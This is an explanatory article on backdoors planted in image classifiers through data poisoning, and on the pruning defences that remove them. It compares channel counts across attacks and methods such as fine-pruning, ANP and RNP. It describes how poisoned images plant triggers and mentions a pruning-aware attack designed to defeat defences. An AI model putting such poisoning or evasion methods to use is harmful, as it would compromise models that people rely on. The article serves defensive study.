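# How trigger type and network architecture change the number of channels that carry a backdoor in image classifiers

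## Backdoors, channels and pruning

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The classifier labels ordinary images correctly, so its owner sees nothing wrong when testing it. When a particular mark or distortion (the trigger) appears in an image, the classifier returns a label the attacker chose. The risk arises because many people download trained networks, pay someone else to do the training, or train on images they did not collect. In the standard demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a backdoored detector for US traffic signs and stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The network labelled the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

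A backdoor often depends on a small part of the network. Pruning a modest number of convolutional channels can disable the trigger with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. The number of channels that must be removed varies across published experiments, but these experiments also differ in the trigger, the network and the way they count channels, often in all three at once. It is therefore unclear whether the number depends on the trigger, the network or the counting method.

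### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels to the target label, and the network is then trained as normal. For a patch trigger, the poisoned image is x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m, where x is the original image, p the pattern, m a mask marking where the pattern goes, and ⊙ pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

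Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average error. The poisoned images might show frogs, ships and trucks, all labelled "bird", with only the trigger in common. Detecting the trigger is therefore an easy way to get their labels right, and it doesn't interfere with classifying clean images, which don't contain it. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images. A backdoor can require very few poisoned images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 to a face dataset of about 600,000 images and reached a success rate above 90%.

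Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target label. Poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger.

The last two have variants that matter when comparing papers. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, leave out test images that already belong to the target class:

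attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ]

Here f is the network, T adds the trigger and y is the true label. Other papers measure success over all triggered test images. With ten classes of equal size, a perfectly accurate network with no backdoor scores 0% by the first definition and 10% by the second, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. That difference matters little when an attack succeeds 99% of the time, but after pruning it can determine whether a remaining success rate of 10% counts as a surviving backdoor. Poisoning rates can also mislead, since some papers give the poisoned fraction of one class. If there are ten equal classes, poisoning 30% of one class means poisoning 3% of the dataset.

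### What a channel is, and what removing one does

A convolutional layer receives a stack of two-dimensional maps. For the first layer, these are the red, green and blue planes of the image. Each filter in the layer is a small block of weights, often 3×3 positions wide and deep enough to cover every incoming map. The filter slides across the stack and produces one number at each position, and those numbers form a new map. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016), a paper about reducing the computation networks need, states that one filter generates one feature map. From here on, "channel" means a feature map together with its filter, so a layer with 512 filters has 512 channels.

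Removing a channel deletes its filter, its feature map, and the slices of the next layer's filters that take that map as input. All other weights stay the same. Setting the map to zero has the same effect without changing the network's shape.

Papers use "neuron" and "kernel" inconsistently. Gu and colleagues (2017) use "neuron" for a single position in a map, so a channel contains many neurons that share a filter. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain in a footnote that "pruning a neuron" means removing one of a layer's output channels. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) calls its first step neuron unlearning and its second filter recovering. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, equate neurons with "kernels", a word that in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* means one two-dimensional slice of a filter. The neuron counts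 that these pruning papers report for convolutional layers are nearly always channel counts.

The idea that a few channels might carry a backdoor goes back to the BadNets experiments. In the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared only to detect the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, which they attributed partly to signs appearing at many sizes and angles, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that activated only when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in face and speech recognition, and showed that removing channels with low activation on clean inputs could disable the backdoor.

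A backdoor channel is one whose removal weakens the backdoor much more than it harms normal classification. This practical definition can include channels that contribute to both.

### The trigger families

The simplest trigger is a local patch. BadNets, the standard example, uses a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of a digit image, or a sticker on a traffic sign. The patch looks the same in every image and leaves the other pixels unchanged.

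Blended attacks overlay a fixed, semi-transparent picture on the whole image. Chen and colleagues computed α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original image, k is the added picture and α is its opacity. They used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as k. An attacker can use a low α in training to avoid notice and a higher α at test time to make the trigger more effective.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp as the trigger instead of an added pattern. It draws random shifts on a coarse grid (4×4 in the experiments), interpolates them smoothly across the image, and warps every poisoned image with the resulting field. Networks trained in the ordinary way tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. To prevent this, the attackers also trained on images with randomly altered warps and correct labels.

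Sample-specific triggers differ for each image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) train the classifier jointly with a second network that generates each image's trigger from the image itself. In part of the training, they put one image's trigger on another image and keep the correct label, so that each trigger works only on its own image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, triggers succeeded 99.32% of the time on their own images, and the classifier correctly labelled 88.16% of images carrying another image's trigger.

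The other common sample-specific attack, SSBA, needs no control over training. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses an encoder network to hide a short string in each image as faint noise. The string stays the same, but the noise depends on the image.

Clean-label attacks poison only images that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the labels finds no mistakes. This makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the network can classify a correctly labelled image of a bird by recognising the bird, without using the trigger. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to target-class images, only one class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. Their label-consistent attack first makes the poisoned images harder to recognise, either by adding a small adversarial perturbation or by using a generative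 model to move them slightly towards another class. The trigger is then an easier clue to the label than the object in the image.

SIG, the second standard clean-label attack, uses a faint signal over the whole image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a brightness ramp to digits and a sinusoidal wave to traffic signs, and left the images otherwise unchanged. This method required them to poison more images, and on digits, success fell rapidly when they poisoned less than 20% of the target class.

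*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences in one codebase, classifies attacks by whether the attacker controls the training process, as well as by how the trigger looks. The table follows this classification except in the "same trigger" column, where WaNet needs a qualification.

| Attack | Change to the image | Same trigger every time? | Labels changed? | Attacker controls training? |
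|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | Yes | Yes | No |
| WaNet | Slight bending of the whole image | Same warp, different pixel changes | Yes | Yes |
| Input-aware | Generated local pattern | No | Yes | Yes |
| SSBA | Invisible noise over the whole image | No | Yes | No |
| Label-consistent | Patch, on an image made harder to classify | Yes | No | No |
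| SIG | Faint ramp or wave over the whole image | Yes | No | No |

Wu and colleagues class WaNet as sample-specific, which is fair if one looks at the pixels, because the same warp moves a dog's ear in one picture and a ship's mast in another. As the last column shows, WaNet and the input-aware attack also use special training procedures. If these attacks occupy unusual numbers of channels, the cause could as easily be their training procedures as their triggers.

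### The networks and their channel totals

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a plain stack of layers. Each convolutional layer takes only the previous layer's output as input, sometimes after pooling has shrunk it. If a defender removes a channel, all later layers lose its information unless another channel in the same layer also carries it.

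In ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a skip connection adds the input x of a block of layers to the block's computed result F(x), so the block outputs F(x) + x. The addition is channel by channel, so channel 17 of the output contains channel 17 of the input, even if channel 17 is removed from the block's last convolution. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) reports a sign of this in a backdoored ResNet-18, where the trigger activated almost the same channel numbers in the last two blocks. The defence in that paper prunes a channel number across a whole group of connected layers at once, which can be counted as removing one channel or several.

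Compact networks for phones and other small devices split the convolution into two steps. *MobileNets* (2017) describes a depthwise convolution, which applies one filter to each input channel, followed by a 1×1 convolution that mixes the results. *MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) places the depthwise step in a widened middle layer and runs the shortcuts between narrow layers. Each output channel of a depthwise layer depends on only one input channel. If that input channel is pruned, the output channel has no input, but a count that ignores this dependence would still include it as a surviving channel.

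To compare counts across networks one needs the totals. They follow from the published layer widths:

| Layers | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 channels wide | 2 × 64 = 128 | 5 × 64 = 320 |
| 128 wide | 2 × 128 = 256 | 4 × 128 = 512 |
| 256 wide | 3 × 256 = 768 | 4 × 256 = 1,024 |
| 512 wide | 6 × 512 = 3,072 | 4 × 512 = 2,048 |
| 1×1 convolutions on shortcuts | none | 128 + 256 + 512 = 896 |
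| **Total** | **4,224** | **4,800** |

Xiao and colleagues give the same count, 4,224, for a ten-class VGG-16. This excludes the fully connected layers at the end. In the original VGG-16, two of those layers have 4,096 units each, and counting them would nearly triple the total.

The ResNet-18 total depends on how the shortcuts change the number of channels where the maps change size. He and colleagues offer two methods. Padding the missing channels with zeros uses no filters and gives a total of 3,904 channels, while using 1×1 convolutions adds 896 filters and brings the total to 4,800. Including the ten outputs of a ten-class classifier, which are not channels, gives 4,810. This 0.2% difference explains why two papers can report slightly different totals for the same network.

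Dividing a channel count (the number of channels a stated method removes) by the network's total number of channels gives a channel share. One per cent is about 42 channels in VGG-16 and 48 in ResNet-18. The final convolutional layer has 512 channels in both networks, so removing half of it removes 6.1% of the channels in VGG-16 and 5.3% in ResNet-18. "50% pruned" can mean half the last layer or half the network. Half the network is more than eight times as many channels as half the last layer in VGG-16, and more than nine times as many in ResNet-18.

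### Trigger, network or method

The type of trigger may affect how many channels carry a backdoor. Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed trigger is simple enough for a network to encode in a few independent neurons, and that this may not be true when the trigger changes with each image. They offer this as a probable explanation of why pruning works, not a measured result.

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) makes a similar argument about clean-label attacks. It tests one on spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. Pruning one late layer until clean accuracy had fallen by four points did not reliably reduce attack success. The paper argues that a clean-label poison never changes the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean images already use. But BadNets can also work by poisoning data alone, and in that case the network did develop dedicated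 neurons. The result may well be right for these networks, but the explanation isn't specific to clean-label attacks.

A trigger doesn't fix the number of channels that carry a backdoor, because the attacker can also influence it. Liu and colleagues built a "pruning-aware" attack that concentrates clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons.

Every count also depends on the stopping rule, the condition under which the defender stops pruning. A method that prunes until clean accuracy drops by four points will keep removing channels after the backdoor stops working, if the network can lose them without reaching that limit. The final count then reflects the network's spare capacity as much as the backdoor. Nearly three quarters of VGG-16's channels are in 512-channel layers, compared with a little over half of ResNet-18's (counting shortcuts), so even the same rule starts with a different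 proportion of late channels in each network.

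## How the channels carrying a backdoor are counted

The channel count depends on the score and the stopping rule the defender chooses. The defender ranks channels by a score meant to identify the ones that carry the backdoor, then prunes them in that order until the stopping rule is met. The five scores relevant here differ in what they require from the defender.

| Method | What the defender needs | Which channels look suspicious |
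|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Clean images | Those least active on clean images |
| Trigger-activated change | Clean images and the trigger | Those whose output the trigger changes most |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | Only the weights | Those with unusually large weights for their layer |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | Clean images | Those where small weight changes cause errors |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) | Clean images | Those the network turns down when it relearns a task it was made to forget |

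In the formulas below, hₖ(x) is the feature map that channel k produces for image x, and T(x) is the same image with the trigger added.

### Activity on clean images

Fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues introduced, assumes that a channel for detecting the trigger stays quiet when there is no trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network and computes

activity(k) = average of hₖ(x) over all clean images and all positions in the map

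The defender then removes channels from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, and checks clean accuracy after each removal. When accuracy falls below a chosen limit, the defender stops pruning and fine-tunes the network on clean images. Fine-tuning changes the remaining weights but not the channel count.

Liu and colleagues describe three phases as a defender removes channels. The defender first removes channels that are idle on both clean and triggered images, which has no effect. Next come channels that only the trigger activates, and the attack starts to fail. After that, the defender is removing channels that clean images need. In their face, speech and traffic-sign recognition networks, attack success dropped sharply only after the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the last layer's channels. The speech network has 256 channels in that layer, so the defender had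 to remove at least 174. That count includes the idle channels removed first, so it does not measure the size of the backdoor.

Scoring channels by their activity on clean images can't separate idle channels from backdoor channels, and it misses backdoor channels that clean images also activate. Liu and colleagues exploited the second weakness with their pruning-aware attack. On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning reduced attack success. They also point out that a backdoor could work by suppressing channels that clean images activate, or by how strongly it activates a shared channel, neither of which can be detected from activity on clean images.

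Papers also differ in how much clean accuracy they let pruning remove. Liu and colleagues evaluated their defence after a loss of about four percentage points. For its comparison with fine-pruning, *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* pruned the last layer of ResNet-18 until clean accuracy fell below 80%, a loss of roughly 13 points for most of its networks.

### Response to the trigger

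A researcher who has the trigger can measure each channel's response directly. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call this the trigger-activated change:

TAC(k) = average over x of ‖hₖ(x) − hₖ(T(x))‖

The double bars denote the size of the difference between the two maps (the square root of the summed squared differences). In some layers of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels changed far more than the rest.

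Defenders don't normally know the trigger, so this measure is a research tool and not a defence. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) treats a slightly different version as the ideal measure of a channel's contribution, and argues that fine-pruning, channel Lipschitz pruning, ANP and RNP often agree poorly with it. That version averages the signed difference hₖ(T(x)) − hₖ(x) rather than its size, so increases and decreases can cancel. If a trigger raises a single output by 3 on half the images and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the signed average is 0 while the average size is 3. This is unlikely to matter much for a patch that always changes a channel's output in the same direction, but it could matter a great deal for a trigger whose pixels change with the image.

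I would also be careful about treating either version as the truth.

 

A channel may respond strongly to the trigger but have no effect on later layers, so removing it does not weaken the attack. A trigger blended across the whole image changes every pixel, so nearly every channel's output changes slightly, and the number of channels counted as responding depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

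Removing channels one at a time tests influence more directly. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, compute two effects for each channel, where the loss is the training error:

clean effect(k) = loss on clean images without k − loss on clean images with k

backdoor effect(k) = loss on triggered images without k − loss on triggered images with k

For the second formula, the "correct" label is the attacker's target, so a positive value means that removing the channel weakens the backdoor. In tests of six attacks on ResNet-18, some channels had positive values for both effects. These hybrid channels serve both tasks, and whether to count them as backdoor channels depends on how much clean accuracy one is willing to lose. Removing channels one at a time can also make important channels look unimportant, because if two channels can stand in for each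 other, removing either one alone changes little.

### The weights alone

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a defence that uses no images at all. It relies on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A trigger is a small change to the image with a large effect on the label, so they expected backdoor channels to have high constants. The exact constant is hard to compute, but for channel k in layer l there is an upper bound:

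Lip(k) ≤ σ(Wₗ,ₖ) × σ(Wₗ₋₁) × … × σ(W₁)

Wₗ,ₖ holds the channel's own weights, W₁ to Wₗ₋₁ hold the weights of the earlier layers, and σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare σ(Wₗ,ₖ). The method removes a channel if

σ(Wₗ,ₖ) > layer mean + u × layer standard deviation

with u = 3 on CIFAR-10. It took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

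This rule limits the count whatever the network. In any set of numbers, at most 1/(1 + u²) can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean (Cantelli's inequality). With u = 3, that is a tenth, or 51 channels in a 512-channel layer. If a backdoor occupied a fifth of the layer, its channels would raise the mean and the standard deviation, and the rule could not flag them all. Zheng and colleagues found that the best u for VGG-16 was about 9, which allows at most 6 removals in a layer of that size.

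The bound also covers every possible change to the image, not just the trigger, so a channel can score highly because it responds strongly to something useful. The evidence that high scores identify backdoor channels is that they correlate with trigger-activated change in a BadNets network and that pruning by this score usually works. *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, criticises the method for relying on an upper bound without fully explaining how each channel's constant relates to the whole network's. In tests by Li and colleagues, the method left attack success between 58% and 66% for three attacks that shape the network's internal features or optimise the trigger.

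### Sensitivity to changed weights

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) changes the network's weights instead of the image. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied each channel's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. They chose the δ and ξ that caused the most errors on clean images within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. Backdoored networks failed more easily than clean ones under the same budget, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger. Poisoning also enlarges the target class, so Wu and Wang tested whether this imbalance was the cause by training a clean network on similarly unbalanced data. That network was about as robust as the ordinary clean network, which rules out the imbalance.

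To choose channels, they give each one a mask value m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and minimise

α × loss(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) × max loss((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

where w and b are the weights and biases, and the maximum is over all δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The first term keeps clean accuracy high. The second rewards masks that leave the network stable when someone perturbs it, which pushes the masks of sensitive channels towards zero. By default α is 0.2, ε is 0.4, and the method removes every channel whose mask ends below 0.2. It keeps the biases, so a "removed" channel outputs a constant and not necessarily zero. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output, the perturbations and masks apply to the rescaling parameters instead.

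Clean networks also have sensitive channels, though fewer or weaker ones. Wu and Wang had to prune about one percentage point more of the network to stop the attack after 2,000 optimisation steps than after shorter runs. They suspect that sensitive channels unrelated to the backdoor get small masks late in the optimisation. If so, an ANP count includes some false positives, and longer runs produce more of them.

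### Unlearning and recovery

RNP has three steps:

1. Change all the weights θ to increase the loss on clean images, until accuracy falls to about 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. Call the result θ̂.
2. Keep θ̂ fixed, give each channel a mask m between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and choose the masks that minimise loss(m ⊙ θ̂) on the same clean images.
3. Return to the original weights θ and remove every channel whose mask is at or below a threshold.

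The first step mostly destroys the network's ability to classify clean images but spares the backdoor. The damaged network tends to give every image the attacker's target label. The RNP paper's explanation of the second step is that the network repurposes its backdoor channels to make up for the lost clean features. A simpler explanation may be that masks can only turn channels down, and the easiest way to reduce the errors is to turn down the channels that push images towards the target label.

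Unlearning and mask learning are both necessary. On a BadNets ResNet-18, learning the masks without unlearning first left attack success at 100%. Pruning after unlearning, without the masks, removed the backdoor but cut clean accuracy to 40.5%.

RNP never uses the trigger, so it finds backdoor channels only to the extent that unlearning affects them differently from other channels. That difference shrinks when the attacker poisons fewer images. Clean accuracy after RNP was 84.8% with 1% poisoning, compared with 92.22% with 10% poisoning. More clean data can also lower accuracy. For two attacks, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as the defender used more of the clean training set, up to 10%.

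### How the stopping rule fixes the count

The RNP paper reports results at each mask threshold for one ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. The defender had 500 clean images.

| Mask threshold | Channels removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
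| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

The paper's main figure for this attack is 41 channels, or 0.85% of the network's 4,800. For the same network and trigger, the same ranking supports other figures equally well, depending on how much clean accuracy a defender is willing to lose. A defender who accepts a loss of at most one percentage point stops at 23 channels, with the backdoor still working four times out of five. A two-point limit gives 41 channels, a four-point limit 75 and a seven-point limit 178.

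A defender also cannot know that 41 is the right place to stop, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. The paper's usual rule is to stop once clean accuracy has dropped by about two points, which happens to work well here.

The researchers also tried removing a fixed percentage of channels. The smallest percentage they tried, 1%, removed 48 channels and left attack success at 0.47% and clean accuracy at 91.82%. They take this as evidence that thresholds locate backdoor channels more precisely than percentages. However, the threshold and percentage tests differed by only seven removed channels, and the researchers didn't try a percentage below 1%. The difference in results may just reflect which stopping points they tested.

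Removing the first 23 channels reduced attack success by 19 points, and removing the next 18 reduced it by almost 81. The table is compatible with two explanations. The channels may be redundant, so that the attack survives until most of them are gone. Or the decisive channels may happen to rank between 24th and 41st, and many of the earlier removals were unnecessary.

### How far the count moves for one attack

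On a ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor, Wu and Wang varied ANP's perturbation budget ε and the number of steps used to find each perturbation. They kept the mask threshold at 0.2.

| Steps | Removed, ε = 0.1 | Attack success | Removed, ε = 0.4 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 233 | 0.46% |
| 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 239 | 1.30% |
| 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 281 | 5.30% |
| 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 296 | 31.34% |

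The default setting, one step with ε = 0.4, removed 233 channels, about 4.8% of the network. Extra steps removed more channels with both the small and the large budget, but they removed more of the backdoor with the small budget and less of it with the large one. Wu and Wang attribute this to the large budget making many channels sensitive, so that ANP can no longer distinguish the ones that matter. The run that removed the most channels, 296, left the attack working almost a third of the time, so a high count can result from a poor ranking of channels instead of a large backdoor.

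The RNP paper also ran ANP against a Blended backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It reports 42 channels.

| | Wu and Wang | RNP paper |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Random pixels, opacity 0.2 | Random pixels |
| Poisoning | 5% of images outside the target class | 10% |
| Clean images for the defence | 500 | 500 |
| ANP settings | ε = 0.4, α = 0.2 | ε = 0.4, α = 0.2 |
| Stopping rule | Mask below 0.2 | Settings adjusted for each attack |
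| Clean accuracy before and after | 94.82%, 93.44% | 93.10%, 92.31% |
| Attack success after | 0.46% | 0.50% |
| **Channels removed** | **233** | **42** |

The outcomes are almost identical, but one count is five and a half times the other. A difference in how channels are counted doesn't explain this, since the total is about 4,800 in both papers.

The stopping rule may explain part of the difference between the counts, but probably not all of it. A researcher who adjusts the threshold for each attack can stop soon after the attack fails, whereas one who uses a fixed threshold may keep pruning well past that point. But when Wu and Wang pruned their BadNets ResNet-18 in ANP's order, attack success became low only after they had removed about 5% of the channels, or roughly 240. In the RNP paper, ANP needed to prune 94 channels for BadNets. For that attack, at least, stopping earlier on Wu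 and Wang's network would have left the backdoor in place.

The poisoning rate may account for some of the remaining difference. In the RNP paper's tests on BadNets, halving the rate from 10% to 5% reduced clean accuracy after ANP from 91.61% to 78.83%, which suggests that ANP separated the backdoor from useful channels less well at the lower rate. Yet Wu and Wang kept a clean accuracy of 90.20% on BadNets with about 5% poisoning, so the two groups' networks or procedures must differ in some other way. The groups trained their networks separately, and Wu and Wang held back a tenth of the training images.

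The published figures don't show how much each of these causes contributes to the gap. Applying both stopping rules to the same saved network would show how much comes from the rule. Until someone does that, a twofold or threefold difference between two triggers in different papers is weak evidence about the triggers, because counts for the same attack, method and architecture can differ by more than fivefold.

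### Removed, sufficient and responsive channels

"The backdoor uses 41 channels" could mean that a method removed 41 channels, that 41 is the fewest whose removal stops the attack, or that 41 respond to the trigger. Published counts are nearly always the number of channels a method removed.

In a small experiment, Wu and Wang planted a BadNets backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier with two convolutional layers (48 channels in total) and a fully connected layer of 512 units. They then ran Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) on different parts of the network.

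| Where ANP could prune | Removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 99.99% | 99.34% |
| Whole network | 8 | 0.32% | 99.22% |
| Convolutional layers only | 2 | 0.43% | 99.04% |
| Fully connected layer only | 150 | 4.42% | 92.48% |

Removing the two channels in the third row, both in the second convolutional layer, was enough, so the count of 8 for the whole network was four times as large as necessary. Pruning 150 fully connected units weakened the attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by nearly seven points and left more of the backdoor intact than removing the two channels did.

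Wu and Wang suggest that the channels most relevant to a simple trigger are in shallow layers. But the second convolutional layer is also the last one in this network, so the result doesn't show whether depth or layer type matters. The fully connected units must receive the trigger's signal from the previous layer, since the signal has to pass through them to change the label. Many units can respond to a trigger even when removing two channels in an earlier layer is enough to stop the trigger from working.

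In larger networks, it is much harder to find the smallest set of channels whose removal stops the attack. Even if a researcher knew the set was within RNP's 41 channels, there would be about 2.2 trillion subsets to check. Restoring the channels one at a time, and removing again any that revive the attack, would give a smaller set but not necessarily the smallest. The number of channels removed to stop an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the minimum needed.

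Li and colleagues set their threshold to remove exactly 30 channels from every network, so their results can't show whether one attack occupies more channels than another. On a BadNets ResNet-18, this left attack success at 0.47%, whereas RNP left it at 81% after 23 removals and 0.2% after 41. The comparison is rough because the networks came from separate training runs, but it suggests that a different ranking can disable the backdoor by removing fewer than 41 channels.

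There may not even be a single set of channels to find. The RNP paper repeated its BadNets test with pruning restricted to one of ResNet-18's four groups of layers at a time:

| Where RNP could prune | Removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (earliest) | 56 | 9.98% | 73.37% |
| Group 2 | 67 | 9.40% | 88.60% |
| Group 3 | 62 | 9.01% | 93.10% |
| Group 4 (latest) | 55 | 6.50% | 93.61% |
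| All groups | 41 | 0.20% | 92.22% |

These four sets have no channels in common, yet removing any one of them cut attack success from 100% to below 10%. The trigger's signal passes through every group on its way to the output, so a defender can interrupt it at several depths. Clean accuracy fell by 20 points when the removed channels were in the earliest group and did not fall when they were in the latest.

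## Twelve attacks compared on one ResNet-18

The 2023 paper *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* reports on many backdoors that one group planted in the same architecture and pruned with the same tools, which makes the triggers easier to compare.

The researchers planted twelve attacks in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They pruned each network with RNP and, separately, with ANP, using 500 clean images and allowing removals in any layer. They stopped RNP when clean accuracy had dropped by about two percentage points, and adjusted ANP's settings to get the best result on each attack.

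Six of the attacks are familiar from the trigger families above. The other six are:

- Trojan, which stamps a watermark-like patch on the image
- AWP, which plants the backdoor by making small changes to the network's weights
- Adaptive-Blend, a blended trigger with extra measures that make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network
- DFST, which uses a generator to change the style of the image
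- LIRA, which learns an almost invisible trigger together with the classifier
- feature collision, which optimises the backdoor's features so that they coincide with clean ones

In the table, "varied" is the researchers' label for triggers that are not one fixed pattern. Each share is the count divided by the network's 4,800 channels, and "accuracy lost" is in percentage points.

| Attack | Trigger | Removed by RNP | Attack success left | Accuracy lost | Removed by ANP | Attack success left | Accuracy lost |
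|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Fixed | 28 (0.6%) | 0.33% | 0.5 | 42 (0.9%) | 0.50% | 0.8 |
| AWP | Fixed | 40 (0.8%) | 1.04% | 0.1 | 56 (1.2%) | 0.67% | 1.7 |
| BadNets | Fixed | 41 (0.9%) | 0.20% | 1.2 | 94 (2.0%) | 0.53% | 1.8 |
| Trojan | Fixed | 48 (1.0%) | 2.23% | 0.6 | 96 (2.0%) | 1.00% | 0.8 |
| Input-aware | Varied | 59 (1.2%) | 15.24% | 1.2 | 69 (1.4%) | 9.20% | 1.7 |
| SIG | Fixed | 73 (1.5%) | 0.43% | 0.0 | 88 (1.8%) | 1.19% | 1.6 |
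| Adaptive-Blend | Fixed | 78 (1.6%) | 1.09% | 1.8 | 96 (2.0%) | 23.71% | 2.0 |
| DFST | Varied | 83 (1.7%) | 4.61% | 1.7 | 165 (3.4%) | 10.80% | 3.9 |
| WaNet | Varied | 92 (1.9%) | 10.98% | 0.8 | 126 (2.6%) | 13.14% | 1.0 |
| Label-consistent | Fixed | 103 (2.1%) | 8.87% | 1.7 | 135 (2.8%) | 15.20% | 2.0 |
| LIRA | Varied | 112 (2.3%) | 13.51% | 0.5 | 158 (3.3%) | 20.25% | 4.9 |
| Feature collision | Varied | 155 (3.2%) | 1.80% | 3.7 | 199 (4.1%) | 74.75% | 12.7 |

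Every count is below 5% of the network's channels, but the counts differ widely between attacks. RNP removed more than five times as many channels for feature collision as for Blended, and ANP removed nearly five times as many.

The accuracy columns show that the researchers applied the two-point rule loosely. After RNP, the SIG network had lost no accuracy and the feature-collision network had lost 3.7 points. Under a strict limit, they could have pruned the SIG network further and would have had to stop earlier on the feature-collision network.

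The BadNets model lost 1.2 points when 41 channels were removed and 2.2 points at the next mask threshold, which removed 75. Either loss could count as "about two points". With a count of 75, BadNets would rank above the input-aware attack and SIG instead of below them, unless the same reading of the rule also raised their counts.

### Whether complex attacks use more channels

The researchers conclude that complex attacks tend to create more backdoor channels. Their examples are the label-consistent attack, WaNet, feature collision and LIRA, which are the four attacks with the highest RNP counts. They don't define complexity independently of channel count, so these examples can't be used to test the claim.

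Other rows fit it badly. DFST needs a generator to restyle images, and ANP removed more channels for it than for any other attack except feature collision, yet it isn't among the examples. The input-aware attack trains a second network to produce its triggers, but it has lower counts than SIG, which adds the same wave to every image. The label-consistent attack uses a grid pattern like the one in BadNets, plus adversarial noise, and RNP removed two and a half times as many channels for it as for BadNets.

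Dividing the attacks into fixed and varied triggers is a fairer test, since the division doesn't depend on the counts. RNP's median count is 48 for the seven fixed triggers and 92 for the five varied ones. ANP's medians are 94 and 158. In a random split of the twelve RNP counts into groups of seven and five, the group of five would rank this high only about one time in forty.

So the difference is probably not due to chance, but the trigger may not be its cause. In at least four of the five varied-trigger attacks (input-aware, WaNet, LIRA and DFST), the attacker also controls the training process, while most of the fixed-trigger attacks need only poisoned data. Feature collision, which has the highest count, also differs from the rest in its goal, since it sends images from only one class to the target.

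### Where RNP and ANP disagree

ANP removed more channels than RNP for every attack, and 45% more in total. Its count was 17% higher for the input-aware attack and 129% higher for BadNets.

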